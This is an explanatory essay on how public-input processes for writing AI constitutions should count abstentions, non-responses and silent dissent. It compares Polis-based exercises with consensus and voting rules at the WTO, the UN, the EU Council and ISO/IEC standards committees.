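# How collective processes for setting AI values should treat abstention and silent dissent

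## What silence can mean in a collective decision

When a group makes a decision, some members usually register neither a yes nor a no. Some never turn up, some abstain, which means they take part but deliberately vote neither for nor against, and some disagree but keep it to themselves. Anyone who runs a vote has to decide how to treat these people, because a claim such as "two-thirds are in favour" depends on who is counted in the total. Parliaments, treaty organisations and clubs settled on their answers long ago, and the answers differ a good deal. Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have faced the same problem since 2023, when they began to ask members of the public what values an AI system should follow.

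### How values get into an AI system

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to produce text from an enormous body of writing. Its developer then trains it to behave in some ways and not others, for example by paying people to rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. The raters' values influence the model, as do the developer's instructions to them, but nobody can easily tell what those values were.

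The other way is to write the values down. An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer trains a language model to follow. Anthropic has one for its model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. Carlsmith (2026) helped write Claude's constitution and spoke for himself in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. He said such a document can serve as instructions to the model, but he thinks its more important use is in creating and grading training data. With the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic has Claude generate conversations in which the document might be relevant, write responses that fit it and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this data. Training is imperfect, and models do not always behave as the text prescribes. Still, dropping a principle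 during drafting removes one way for it to influence the answers that a very large number of people receive.

The public can also understand and debate a list of written principles far more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues. A natural next step is to ask the public what the list should contain. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited roughly a thousand Americans, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the researchers trained a model on the resulting "public constitution" and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own. The public's text put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than Anthropic's did.

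Two years later OpenAI ran a survey of similar size across 19 countries because, it said, no single person or institution should decide how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. As OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains, participants ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty prompts and gave reasons for their rankings. They never voted on the Model Spec itself. Researchers, with the help of an AI model, inferred from the rankings and reasons what participants would want it to contain. OpenAI then adopted some of the resulting changes, deferred others and set others aside.

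The participants therefore advised the company, which made the decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that staff from across the company approve the final text. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues for keeping the two roles apart. Asking for input without any duty to act on it can be legitimate, but it differs in kind from handing over binding authority. It also changes the effect of silence, because someone who ignores a survey gives up a chance to advise, whereas if they ignore a binding vote, others may use their absence to decide for them.

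### Seven kinds of silence

The largest silent group in any of these exercises is the people nobody asked, and their silence gives no information about what they think. OpenAI, for example, accepted only participants who could read English, and it lists that requirement as a source of selection bias in its results.

The silence of people who were invited but did not respond is not much easier to interpret. They may have been busy, distrusted the organisers, or missed the message. The volunteers who maintain the programming language PHP had this problem when voting on changes to it. Their ballots offered only yes and no, so when a colleague cast no vote, the others could not tell whether the colleague had missed the vote or did not feel strongly. According to PHP's *Abstain voting option for RFCs* (an RFC is a formal proposal), some people might even feel compelled to vote just to show that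 they were active. In 2025 the project added an option to abstain.

With online tools, people can be silent on a statement because they were never shown it, which could not happen in a show of hands. The participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise used Polis, a website on which people write short statements and respond to one another's with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that the software presents the statements one at a time in a semi-random order, and that people vote on as many or as few as they like. Their votes count even if they don't reach the end of the list, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Participants*. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, report that, usually, most people vote on a small fraction of the statements and their opinion of the rest remains unknown. Someone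 who takes an active part in the exercise may therefore never have seen a statement that ends up in the constitution.

Some people see the item and choose neither side. In Polis they press a button labelled "Pass / Unsure", for at least three possible reasons. For example, the item might be a proposed principle that an AI system should refuse to discuss doses of prescription drugs. A nurse who sees danger in both refusing and answering is unsure, and might choose a side after another hour's thought. Someone who would never ask an AI system about drugs may be indifferent to the outcome. A third person cares about the outcome but thinks pharmacists know best and wants to defer to them. Counting the third person's pass as a no would frustrate their wish for better-informed people to settle the matter. The nurse's pass is a reason to hold the item back for more discussion.

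Polis's developers intend the "pass" button to cover many meanings. In a public discussion of its design, *An icon for "pass"?*, they decided against giving it a picture because any picture would suggest one meaning and discourage the others. They also reasoned that a broad third option makes the meanings of "agree" and "disagree" clearer. But in the same discussion, a Dutch team reported that its test users were unsure what the third option was for and felt little inclination to use it. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, written by an experienced facilitator, gives further reasons people pass, some of them close to disagreement: the statement mixes good and bad, rests on a premise they reject, or uses stronger language than they would.

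That leaves silent dissent, the disagreement that a person holds but does not register. Civic Nebraska's *For democracy, let’s give up the right to remain silent* summarises a well-known account of it, the "spiral of silence". On this account, people dread isolation, so they gauge the prevailing opinion and keep quiet when they believe theirs is unpopular. Those who believe they are in the majority speak confidently, which makes the unpopular view look rarer than it is. If this is right, people who stay silent in a public setting tend to oppose whichever side seems to be winning. Silent dissenters are also hard to identify, because they may stay at home or pass, and under enough pressure some will vote yes.

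Organisations often distinguish deliberate abstention from absence. The Linux Foundation's *Abstain Voting* explains that, in polls run on the foundation's software, people who abstain count as participants and people who never respond do not. *Voting Options in Standards Development*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), says that committees that write product standards make the same distinction because abstentions count towards a quorum, the minimum number of returned ballots, and a vote without one may be invalid. But a tally of abstentions does not show why members abstained, and some may be indifferent while others are hostile.

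### Unanimity, consensus and two kinds of majority

In the strict sense, unanimity requires every member to expressly support the decision. Consensus requires only that nobody make a blocking objection, and institutions differ on what counts as blocking. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), for instance, only a formal objection from a member present at the meeting blocks consensus. A member who thinks a proposal is mediocre but does not object therefore prevents unanimity but not consensus.

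The effect of an abstention depends on which kind of majority a rule requires. A majority of votes cast is more than half of the yes and no votes, so abstentions have no effect. Robert's Rules' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the guidance that accompanies the most widely used American manual on running meetings, treats the phrase "abstention votes" as a contradiction in terms, because to abstain is to refrain from voting. A majority of all members is more than half of everyone entitled to vote, whether or not they do, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. Doria (2009), in *Abstentions*, quoted the manual's warning about this effect when the council of an internet governance body was choosing between such rules. Abstentions also have the effect of a no if the rule requires a majority of all members present.

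The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, uses several of these rules. For a simple majority, as EU Monitor's *Council decides by simple majority* explains, more than half of all the states must vote in favour, however many take part. About 80% of the Council's legislative work needs a "qualified majority", which the Council of the EU's *Voting system* defines as at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. If 14 states vote yes and 13 abstain, the proposal fails even though no state voted against it. On sensitive subjects such as tax, the Council requires unanimity, which gives every state a veto. This is looser than strict unanimity, because an abstention, which counts against a proposal under qualified majority, does not block it here.

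### One vote, counted several ways

Suppose a developer invites 100 people to vote on a principle for an AI constitution. Forty say yes, 15 say no, 20 pass and 25 never answer. The share in favour depends on whether the denominator includes those who passed or never answered.

| Who counts | Number of people | Share saying yes | More than half needed | Two-thirds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who said yes or no | 55 | 73% | Passes | Passes |
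| Those who took part, including passes | 75 | 53% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone invited | 100 | 40% | Fails | Fails |

Under a two-thirds rule, the principle passes if only votes cast are counted, but it falls ten votes short if everyone who took part is counted and 27 short if everyone invited is counted. The rows differ only in who is counted, so the developer could truthfully report either "almost three-quarters support" or "a minority of those asked support". Abstentions can also affect whether the vote is valid. If a quorum requires at least 60 responses, neither side could win without the 20 people who passed.

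A non-objection rule gives more extreme results, because the principle can pass or fail with the same private opinions, depending on whether one person is willing to speak up. Any one of the 15 opponents in the group of 100 can stop the principle by objecting formally. If all 15 stay quiet, perhaps because the discussion is public and the proposal looks popular, the principle passes and the minutes show no opposition.

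Which row of the table is correct depends on what the 45 silent people thought of the principle, which the table does not show. True support could be anywhere from 40%, if they all opposed it, to 85%, if they all supported it. To reach two-thirds of the whole hundred, at least 27 of the 45 would have to be supporters. If they split as the voters did, about 33 of them are, and the principle deserves to pass. If many of the 20 passes came from quiet opponents, it probably does not. An organiser who picks a denominator is in effect guessing why people were silent, usually without checking. All three denominators also leave out everyone the developer did not invite, which for a widely used model means nearly everyone the principle will affect.

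### Support across groups

All of these rules count people, so a large enough faction can win under any of them except unanimity or consensus. Bridging is meant to avoid this. It ranks statements according to how well people who otherwise disagree support them, so a statement popular with only one side ranks low. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second ranks higher because its lower approval rate is 30%, compared with 10% for the first, although it has less support overall if the parties are equally large. Some tools use groups that the organisers define in advance, such as political parties. Polis instead uses an algorithm to find "opinion groups" of participants who voted alike. Silence affects both the grouping and the ranking, because the software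 can place people only by the votes they cast and must then estimate how well a group supports a statement that many of its members never saw.

### Five views of what silence should count for

In the WTO and much of the work of the United Nations, a member who has the chance to object and stays silent is taken to agree. Standards bodies, the committees that write technical specifications, care less about how many people object than about whether anyone has answered them, so a committee should try to resolve a serious objection even if only one member holds it. A stricter view counts only those who said yes as supporting a proposal. A statistical approach treats silence as missing data and estimates what the silent think from what the organisers know about them. Others doubt that the group needs to reach a single answer, and would record and publish the disagreement instead of settling it.

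The five views disagree on three questions. The first is how much the treatment of silence changes the text of an AI constitution. If the same principles survive under every rule, much of the disagreement has little practical effect. The second is what happens to an intense minority, a small group to whom a decision matters far more than it does to the majority, and whose few votes are easily lost among the passes and blanks. The third and hardest is whether the absence of objection makes the result legitimate, so that people who never said yes have reason to accept it.

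## The view that silence counts as assent: the WTO and the United Nations

A government may dislike a proposed text but be willing to accept it. A yes-or-no ballot forces it to endorse or oppose the text, and neither choice describes its position. The WTO, whose 166 members negotiate trade rules, avoids this problem by having the chair of a meeting ask only whether anyone objects. The United Nations (UN) does the same for many of its decisions.

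### The case for deciding by non-objection

Ministers have to defend at home what they accept abroad. A minister whose parliament is hostile to a text may be unable to vote for it but able to let it through, perhaps with a statement of regret. At a WTO meeting in May 2024, the United States urged members to work out what they could live with, even if they did not like it. Van den Bossche (2025), a former chair of the WTO's appeals court, recounts the discussion in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*.

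Consensus also means that no member is outvoted. Wolfe and Ungphakorn (2025), in *On the Rocks*, give this as a main reason why WTO members insist on consensus although their rules allow voting. Many trade agreements need new legislation in each country, and a parliament is less likely to pass it if other countries imposed the agreement by majority. Van den Bossche similarly argues that a minority is unlikely to obey a majority decision that goes against its vital interests. He also contrasts the WTO, where the smallest member can stop a decision as easily as the largest, with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where richer members have more votes.

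Requiring an explicit yes from everyone would protect governments just as well, but a large body would decide very little. Suppose each of the WTO's 166 members had a 1% chance of failing to reply for a reason unrelated to the text, such as an election at home or an ambassador still waiting for instructions. If those chances were independent, all 166 would say yes only about 19% of the time, even to a text that nobody opposed. The same text would always pass under a non-objection rule.

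The last argument is that treating silence as assent takes account of how strongly members feel. A majority vote gives a mild preference the same weight as a vital interest. Delegates who must object openly risk losing their colleagues' goodwill, so they have a reason to save their objections for what matters most to them. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, members expected one another to block a decision only if a vital national interest was at stake. If members behave that way, a minority that feels strongly, even a single member, gets protection that no majority rule would give it.

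Treating silence as assent assumes that any member who would reject the text knows a decision is coming, can bear the consequences of objecting, and will be heard by the chair. When those conditions hold, silence is fairly good evidence that a member can tolerate the result, though it is never good evidence that the member likes it.

### The WTO rule, piece by piece

Under a footnote to Article IX:1 of the Marrakesh Agreement, the 1994 treaty that founded the WTO, a WTO body has reached consensus unless a member present when it makes the decision "formally objects". Naidu (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, splits this rule into three requirements: a meeting of a WTO body, the presence of members, and the absence of a formal objection. Naidu works for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, and is wary of loosening the rule.

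Members must object at the meeting where the decision is taken, so a chair who has heard no complaints in informal talks beforehand does not yet have a decision. Because the rule counts only objections from members who are present, an absent ambassador cannot block a proposal, whether they are boycotting the meeting or stuck in another one. The objection must also be formal, so a delegate can criticise a proposal at length and still let it pass.

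Under the footnote, the body is "deemed" to have decided by consensus, so nobody has to claim that the quiet members agree. The treaty gives their silence a legal effect, which governments accepted when they joined. A developer that trains a model on a principle and announces that the public supports it is instead making a claim about what people think, and would need evidence for it.

If members cannot reach consensus, Article IX:1 provides for a vote, with one vote per member. They have used this provision once, in July 1995, when the General Council, the WTO's main standing body, voted to admit Ecuador. Members soon concluded that they had misread the rules, because there was a consensus for admission anyway. According to Wolfe and Ungphakorn, members have since refused to vote even on choosing a director-general, because they fear setting a precedent for votes on bigger matters. In practice,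 therefore, an objection blocks a decision.

A single WTO member can block a decision that almost every other member supports. In February 2024, 126 members asked the WTO to add an agreement on making foreign investment easier to its rulebook. The agreement would have bound only the members that joined it, and 90 of the 126 were developing countries, but India objected. In the talks on fishing subsidies, the chair reported in December 2024 that every member except India and Indonesia was prepared to accept his text. The United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges since the Obama administration. By April 2025, a group of 130 members had made the same proposal to start appointments 86 times, and the United States had objected every time.

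Reformers often blame a confusion between consensus and unanimity. In its January 2026 submission on WTO reform, the EU called equating the two a "misguided practice". Press reports can make the same mistake, as when Manitoba Co-operator's *WTO chair rules out reform deal at next major meeting, document shows* describes a rule under which all 166 members must agree to new trade deals. But the difference matters only for members who stay silent. India formally objected to the investment agreement, and a formal objection defeats a proposal under either rule. The EU wants members to object less often, but the legal distinction cannot bring that about by itself.

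### The same silence with the opposite effect

When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case and writes a report, which takes effect once the members adopt it. Under GATT, adoption required consensus, so the losing government could block the ruling against it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule, and members now adopt a report unless they decide by consensus *not* to adopt it or one of the parties appeals. Members can reject a report only if the winning government doesn't object, so adoption is practically automatic.

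If 165 members dislike a report and one supports it, any of the 165 can block it under the ordinary rule, but under the reversed rule the one supporter can get it adopted by objecting to its rejection. The definition of consensus and the members' opinions are the same in both cases. The result differs because the founders chose a different default for when members do not all agree. Anyone who designs a non-objection procedure also has to choose this default, and the choice can matter more than the number of people who speak.

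The United States got round the reversed rule by blocking the appointment of appeal judges, which requires ordinary consensus. Since December 2019 the appeals court has had too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and members cannot adopt the panel's ruling while the appeal is waiting to be heard.

### How the United Nations treats silence

The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopts most of its resolutions without voting. The president asks whether she may assume that the Assembly wishes to adopt the draft, waits briefly and brings down the gavel. Any state can ask for a vote instead, but it may well lose, and a state that opposes a popular resolution gains little by showing how isolated it is. Its silence is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance than the silence of a WTO member, which could have blocked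 the text alone by objecting.

The Assembly partly makes up for this by letting states record their reservations. After adoption, a delegate can give an "explanation of position" to say how the government interprets the text or what it regrets in it. A government can also disassociate itself from a paragraph, or from the whole document, without stopping the adoption. In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration on international cooperation, without a vote on the text. Russia had proposed an amendment, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. Russia then distanced itself from the consensus. The minutes record this dispute, but the phrase "adopted without a vote" does not reveal it.

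When the Assembly does vote, rule 86 of its rules of procedure treats states that abstain as not voting, so a resolution can pass with very few votes in favour if enough states abstain.

The Assembly used both methods in setting up its scientific panel on AI, a body of 40 experts who are to assess the technology's risks and opportunities. The Pact for the Future's annex on digital technology included a commitment to create the panel, and in August 2025 the Assembly established it through resolution 79/325, again without a vote. When the Assembly was due to appoint the experts in February 2026, the United States objected that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate, and the Assembly held a vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 states recorded no position.

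Support was 98% under rule 86, but 61% as a share of all member states. The appointments would have failed under the WTO's rule because one state present formally objected. The vote also shows that the quiet adoption of the previous August was weak evidence of American support for the panel.

### Abstention in the Security Council

In the UN Security Council, silence does not help a resolution pass. Nine of the 15 members must vote yes, so a draft that nobody opposed and nobody supported would fail. The five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) also have a veto. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires their "concurring votes" on matters of substance, which on a natural reading means that all five must vote yes.

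The Council has never applied it that way. From its early years, permanent members that did not support a resolution but did not want to block it would abstain, and the Council would treat the resolution as adopted. When the Council asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on South Africa's occupation of Namibia, South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, had abstained. The Court disagreed in its 1971 opinion. It found that Council members had consistently accepted over many years that a voluntary abstention by a permanent member does not prevent adoption, and pointed out that a permanent member need only vote no to block a resolution.

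The Security Council is about as favourable a case as there could be for treating silence as assent. Each permanent member is present and can block a resolution by voting against it. Each also knows exactly what an abstention will do, because its meaning comes from a practice that all five have used themselves. A member of the public who presses "Pass / Unsure" on a website has no such practice to rely on and cannot know how the organisers will interpret the response.

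### The silence procedure of 2020

In March 2020, when the pandemic prevented the General Assembly from meeting, the Assembly authorised its president to circulate draft decisions by letter under a silence procedure. States had at least 72 hours to object. If none did, the decision stood, and the Assembly would take note of it when meetings resumed.

In early April, the Assembly used the silence procedure to adopt a resolution on global solidarity against the virus. A rival Russian draft failed after the United States, the European Union and others objected. In an ordinary session Russia could have asked for a vote, but under the silence procedure one objection was enough to block a draft. The procedure therefore gave every member a veto in a body that normally decides by majority, even though the Assembly had not amended its majority rules.

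The effect of silence and of a lone objection in each of these procedures is as follows.

| Procedure | If every member stays silent | If one member objects |
|---|---|---|
| WTO, ordinary decision | Passes | Fails |
| WTO, adopting a dispute ruling | Passes | Still passes, unless all members present agree to reject it |
| General Assembly, without a vote | Passes | Can go to a vote, which the objector may lose |
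| General Assembly, 2020 silence procedure | Passes at the deadline | Fails |
| Security Council, matter of substance | Fails for lack of nine yes votes | Fails only if the objector is a permanent member or fewer than nine vote yes |

### When the chair does not hear the objection

Governments at the UN's annual climate conferences have never agreed on a voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus. They have no agreed definition of consensus either, which gives the chair a good deal of discretion in deciding whether they have reached it.

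In Cancún in 2010, Bolivia's delegate said that his country did not agree to the proposed package. The president of the conference, the Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, answered that consensus did not give one country a veto, and declared the package adopted to loud applause. In Baku in 2024, the president, Mukhtar Babayev, brought down the gavel on a goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. India's delegate then rejected the goal and complained that the president had ignored India's request to speak before the decision, but the goal stood, as the Cancún package had.

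Espinosa's choice is the easier one to defend. Everyone had heard Bolivia, nearly all the other governments wanted the package, and a strict rule would have let one delegation block action on a problem that affects all of them. But if a chair can overrule one objector, it is unclear how many it would take to stop a text, or whether the size of their countries matters. A delegate who thinks the chair will press on anyway has less reason to speak, which makes the silence of the other delegations harder to interpret. In Baku even the order of events was in dispute, since India said it had tried to object in time.

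### Could the silent members have objected?

The WTO has a clearer rule than the climate conferences, but its members have also argued recently about whether a chair gave them a proper chance to object. The first dispute was over fishing subsidies. On 20 February 2026 the chair of the negotiating group circulated a draft decision and said he would recommend sending it to ministers for their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March, unless members indicated otherwise by the close of business on 2 March. He did not call a formal meeting.

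Naidu objects that this skipped the footnote's first requirement. At a meeting, members can take the floor, raise points of order and hear from others. A delegate with doubts may be more willing to object after hearing two colleagues do so, whereas someone reading an email alone does not know what the others think. WTO bodies had used silence procedures before, but usually for administrative business or with permission. The budget committee, for example, agreed at a meeting in November 2024 to use one for changes to the staff pension plan. Nobody had given the fisheries chair such permission. By 23 February, after members had reacted, he was reconsidering and looking to hold a formal meeting.

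In the chair's defence, he was short of time and was only proposing to pass a draft to ministers, who could still have refused it. A written deadline can also help a small mission, which may be able to send an email even if it has nobody free to attend a meeting. He allowed ten days for replies, while the UN's 2020 procedure allowed as little as three. But the Assembly had agreed to its procedure in advance, so every state knew what silence would mean before deciding whether to stay silent.

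In the second dispute, the members were present at the General Council's December 2025 meeting, where the chair invited them to endorse an "overall assessment on the way forward" to the Yaoundé conference. Nobody objected, and the Council "so agreed". The United States immediately protested that it had agreed to nothing and that the item was not up for decision. The chair replied that members had endorsed only the general focus of the work, not every detail in the reports. The chair did not treat the protest as a formal objection and carried on with the preparations.

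On a literal reading the chair was right, since no member had formally objected when the decision was made. But the United States says it did not know there was a decision to object to. If one of the best-staffed delegations in Geneva can miss the moment, or can plausibly say that it did, the silence of a mission with two or three diplomats is even weaker evidence of agreement. Naidu adds that others could later cite the phrase "so agreed" to support arrangements that no chair ever put to members for decision. A similar ambiguity had arisen in the reform talks. A draft work plan of 3 February 2026 included a note that the facilitator, the ambassador running those talks, had prepared it on his own responsibility. The version of 17 February left the note out, which made the plan look more like a text members had already accepted.

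A more ordinary problem is that small delegations cannot attend every meeting. At the General Council in October 2026, several of them complained that there were too many meetings on reform, and the chair promised to review the schedule to avoid overlaps (Ungphakorn, 2026, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*). The WTO (2026) reported later that month that members welcomed efforts to streamline meetings because of the constraints on smaller delegations, and wanted documents early enough to consult their capitals. These acknowledgements from the chair and the organisation are better evidence than the complaints of unnamed diplomats.

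Under the footnote, an ambassador who is in a different meeting is absent and so does not object. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) makes the same point about silence procedures, which treat a delegation as consenting when it lacked the resources to follow a file. These complaints undermine the inference from silence to acceptance for the members the rule is supposed to protect most, although they do not establish that any particular text would have failed if every small mission had attended. Regional groups help somewhat. Members of the African Group can divide up the meetings, and one can object on behalf of an absent colleague if somebody has noticed the problem.

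### Proposals to make objecting harder

Most reformers have the opposite worry, that members with little at stake object too easily. The failure of the investment agreement in 2024 prompted the current round of proposals. Nine members, including Singapore, Switzerland, Costa Rica and The Gambia, called for "responsible consensus", meaning that members should weigh the interests of the whole system, be ready to compromise and argue from facts. Türkiye asked how anyone would apply these conditions. The question is reasonable because a government that blocks a text rarely thinks it is being irresponsible.

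Later proposals are more specific. China suggested in 2024 that a member who blocks a decision should give clear and convincing reasons and keep talking to the others about a solution. For agreements among a subset of members, known as plurilaterals, Argentina would require an objector to explain in writing which vital national interest was at risk and to bear the burden of proof. Switzerland has suggested an understanding that members will not block a text that doesn't affect their interests or oblige them to do anything.

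When objectors give reasons, the other members learn what they would have to change, and a government that is blocking one text to win concessions on another has to admit it. India's critics say it is doing roughly this with the investment agreement. India says it opposes negotiations that not all members have approved and wants the WTO to deal first with older promises to developing countries. Blocking is one of the few ways it can keep those promises on the agenda.

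A duty to give reasons also makes objecting harder, especially for a mission with no lawyers to spare. The EU suggests "raising the political cost of blocking decisions". If that works, some governments that would have objected will keep quiet, and more texts will pass. But the case for non-objection assumed that those who really mind could manage to object. The harder it is to object, the less anyone can conclude from silence. Members have noticed this problem. *WTO* (Kanth, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, quotes the official report on the talks of August 2026, in which members asked how written explanations of objections would work while preserving the equal rights of all.

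Some of the EU's other ideas would make it easier for a member to stay out of a decision without blocking it. With "constructive abstention", a member declares that it does not support a text but will not block it. Silence already lets a text pass under the footnote, so the main gain is that the record would no longer suggest that the abstainer was content. An opt-out also frees the member from the obligation. WTO members have used opt-outs before, for instance in the rules on exporting medicines made under compulsory licence. Opt-outs suit treaties, where each government can have its own list of duties, but they would be harder to offer in an AI constitution because a model is trained on the same text for all its users.

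### Australia's two-tier standard

Australia would keep the present rule for decisions of fundamental importance and use a lighter one for procedural and administrative matters, where a decision would pass unless an important part of the interests concerned kept up "sustained opposition", a test borrowed from standards bodies. One member's formal objection alone could no longer prevent a committee from meeting. The EU also wants to stop members from using consensus to block the setting of agendas or the monitoring of existing rules. Van den Bossche would let members vote on procedural matters if someone abuses the consensus rule to block them.

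The idea is attractive because a dispute over an agenda can stop members from discussing anything at all, but members would have to agree on what is procedural. Blocking a meeting's agenda looks procedural, but when the United States did so in a dispute over its sanctions on Venezuela, it denied Venezuela the panel of experts it was entitled to. Appointing appeal judges also looks like administration, yet the lack of judges has disabled the whole system for enforcing rulings. In 2024 the United States suggested that members start practising restraint on procedural questions, but it continued to block the appointments.

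The legal obstacles are just as serious. An amendment to the footnote takes effect only if all members accept it, so the governments that most value the veto can block its removal. Three-quarters of the members could instead adopt an official interpretation of the footnote, but the treaty forbids using interpretation to get around the amendment rules, and opponents would say that a second standard for consensus is a new rule rather than an interpretation of the old one. Australia argues that Article IX:1 already allows a vote when consensus fails, so members could avoid both obstacles by starting to use it. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries reply that deciding by consensus for three-quarters of a century, counting the GATT years, has made the practice binding.

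### The defence of the present rule

The African Group, India, the least developed countries and others want to leave the footnote as it is. They argue that Article IX:1 has no adjective such as "responsible" before the word "consensus", and that they did not agree to one. They also argue that the veto gives poor countries an equal say in an organisation where they have little other leverage. Finally, they reject the diagnosis, arguing that members distrust one another because rich countries have not kept past promises, for example on farm subsidies, and that a new decision rule would not fix that.

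Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that a large majority of WTO members rejected any change to the consensus rule in the summer of 2026. He relies on anonymous sources and clearly favors one side, but the submissions also show broad opposition. Every submission that Naidu reviewed, including those from the reformers, affirms that the WTO should keep deciding by consensus, and the dispute is over what a member must do to withhold consensus.

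The argument from equality is sound but incomplete. It would be hard to design another rule that gives The Gambia as much formal power as China, but in practice the veto has been at least as useful to powerful countries. The most damaging blockade in the WTO's history is the United States' continuing blockade of the appeals court, and African governments are among the 130 members it has frustrated. Poorer countries do not all agree on the matter either, since The Gambia co-sponsored the call for responsible consensus. A veto is also less useful to a delegation that cannot get to the meeting, which suggests that the veto's defenders have as much to gain from fewer meetings and earlier documents as from protecting the footnote.

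The talks have moved slowly. Ministers discussed reform for a day in Yaoundé in March 2026 without a meaningful outcome, according to *TIMELINE* (Ungphakorn and Wolfe, 2026). Members are now aiming for some kind of result at their next ministerial conference, due in 2028, though according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), it is more realistic to say that they are continuing the discussion until the politics change.

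A group of WTO members, which had grown to 67 by October 2026, has negotiated an agreement on electronic commerce. After failing twice to get it into the WTO's rulebook, the participants are going ahead among themselves under interim arrangements. Objectors can keep the agreement out of the rulebook, but they cannot stop other governments from applying it to one another. Members also disagree about how far the WTO may help. In October the United States complained that the director-general had no authority to act as the agreement's official custodian without the members' consensus, and the EU replied that she did.

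## The view that objections should be answered, not counted: standards bodies

On committees that write technical standards, someone who objects must explain why, and the committee must answer. If the answer is good enough, the committee can go ahead even though the objector still disagrees. At the WTO, by contrast, a member's objection blocks a text whether its reason is good or bad, and the member need not give one.

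Suppose 99 engineers approve the design of a lift and one objects that its brake slips below freezing. The committee needs to find out whether the objector is right, and counting votes is a poor way to do that. The design is bad if the brake slips, however many people approved it, and it gets no worse if twenty more people repeat a mistaken objection. Judging objections by their reasons also protects minorities, since one person with a good point can delay a decision everyone else supports, and a company gains little by filling the room with its own staff.

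On this view, a member's silence should not affect the decision, because a silent member has neither supported the proposal nor raised a problem for the committee to answer.

### The ISO/IEC definition, phrase by phrase

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to AI. Their members are national standards bodies. Their joint rulebook, the *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), defines consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus also requires a committee to try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

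A note to the definition confirms that "general agreement" does not require unanimity. Opposition is "sustained" only if someone expresses it at a minuted meeting and then maintains it. Objecting only in private, or objecting once and then dropping the matter, does not meet this test, so silent dissent falls outside the definition. The *Directives* do not define "substantial issues", but they refer elsewhere to significant technical disagreements, which suggests that disputes over wording are not enough.

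The phrase "important part of the concerned interests" is the hardest to apply, because it refers to interests, not a number of countries. In a committee on toy safety, a single consumer delegation could be an important part, while ten manufacturers with the same complaint might count as one interest. The *Directives* leave the committee's chair and supporting officials to decide this case by case.

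If the leadership finds that the opposition does not come from an important part of the concerned interests, it records the objection and the work continues. If the opposition does come from an important part, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but does not have to succeed. ISO and IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. Australia would like the WTO to use this test for procedural matters.

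### How a draft standard gets through a ballot

A working group of experts writes a first draft, and the committee circulates it for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it revises the draft until the chair judges that there is consensus. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can be enough.

The draft then goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote called the enquiry. From this stage on, ISO and IEC count votes, and the idea of sustained opposition no longer applies. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members (P-members) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Both calculations exclude abstentions and negative votes without technical comments.

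P-members have a duty to vote. One that misses a ballot gets a reminder, and if it has not replied satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer and must wait a year before asking to return. As an observer it can still vote in enquiries, but its vote no longer counts towards the two-thirds majority. Abstaining satisfies the duty to vote, and ISO and IEC encourage a national body to abstain if it has no agreed position at home or no expert to consult.

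A committee might have 40 P-members, of which 22 vote yes, 12 vote no and 6 abstain. Eight other countries also vote, 7 in favour and 1 against. The result depends on how many of the 12 opponents gave technical reasons.

| What the P-members did | P-member votes in favour (two-thirds needed) | All votes against (a quarter allowed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 opponents gave technical reasons | 22 of 34 (65%) | 13 of 42 (31%) | Fails |
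| Only 8 of the 12 gave technical reasons | 22 of 30 (73%) | 9 of 38 (24%) | Passes |
| Only 8 of the 12 did, but the 6 abstainers also voted no with technical reasons | 22 of 36 (61%) | 15 of 44 (34%) | Fails |

In the middle row the draft passes although only 55% of the P-members voted for it and 30% voted against. The four unexplained noes are not counted because the committee cannot act on them. A national body that wants its opposition to count has to say what is wrong with the draft, and it cannot vote yes on condition that the committee makes a change.

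After the enquiry, the committee must again respond to every comment. If it makes technical changes, the revised text usually goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds. Nobody can change the technical content at that point, so the committee holds any new comments until the next revision of the standard.

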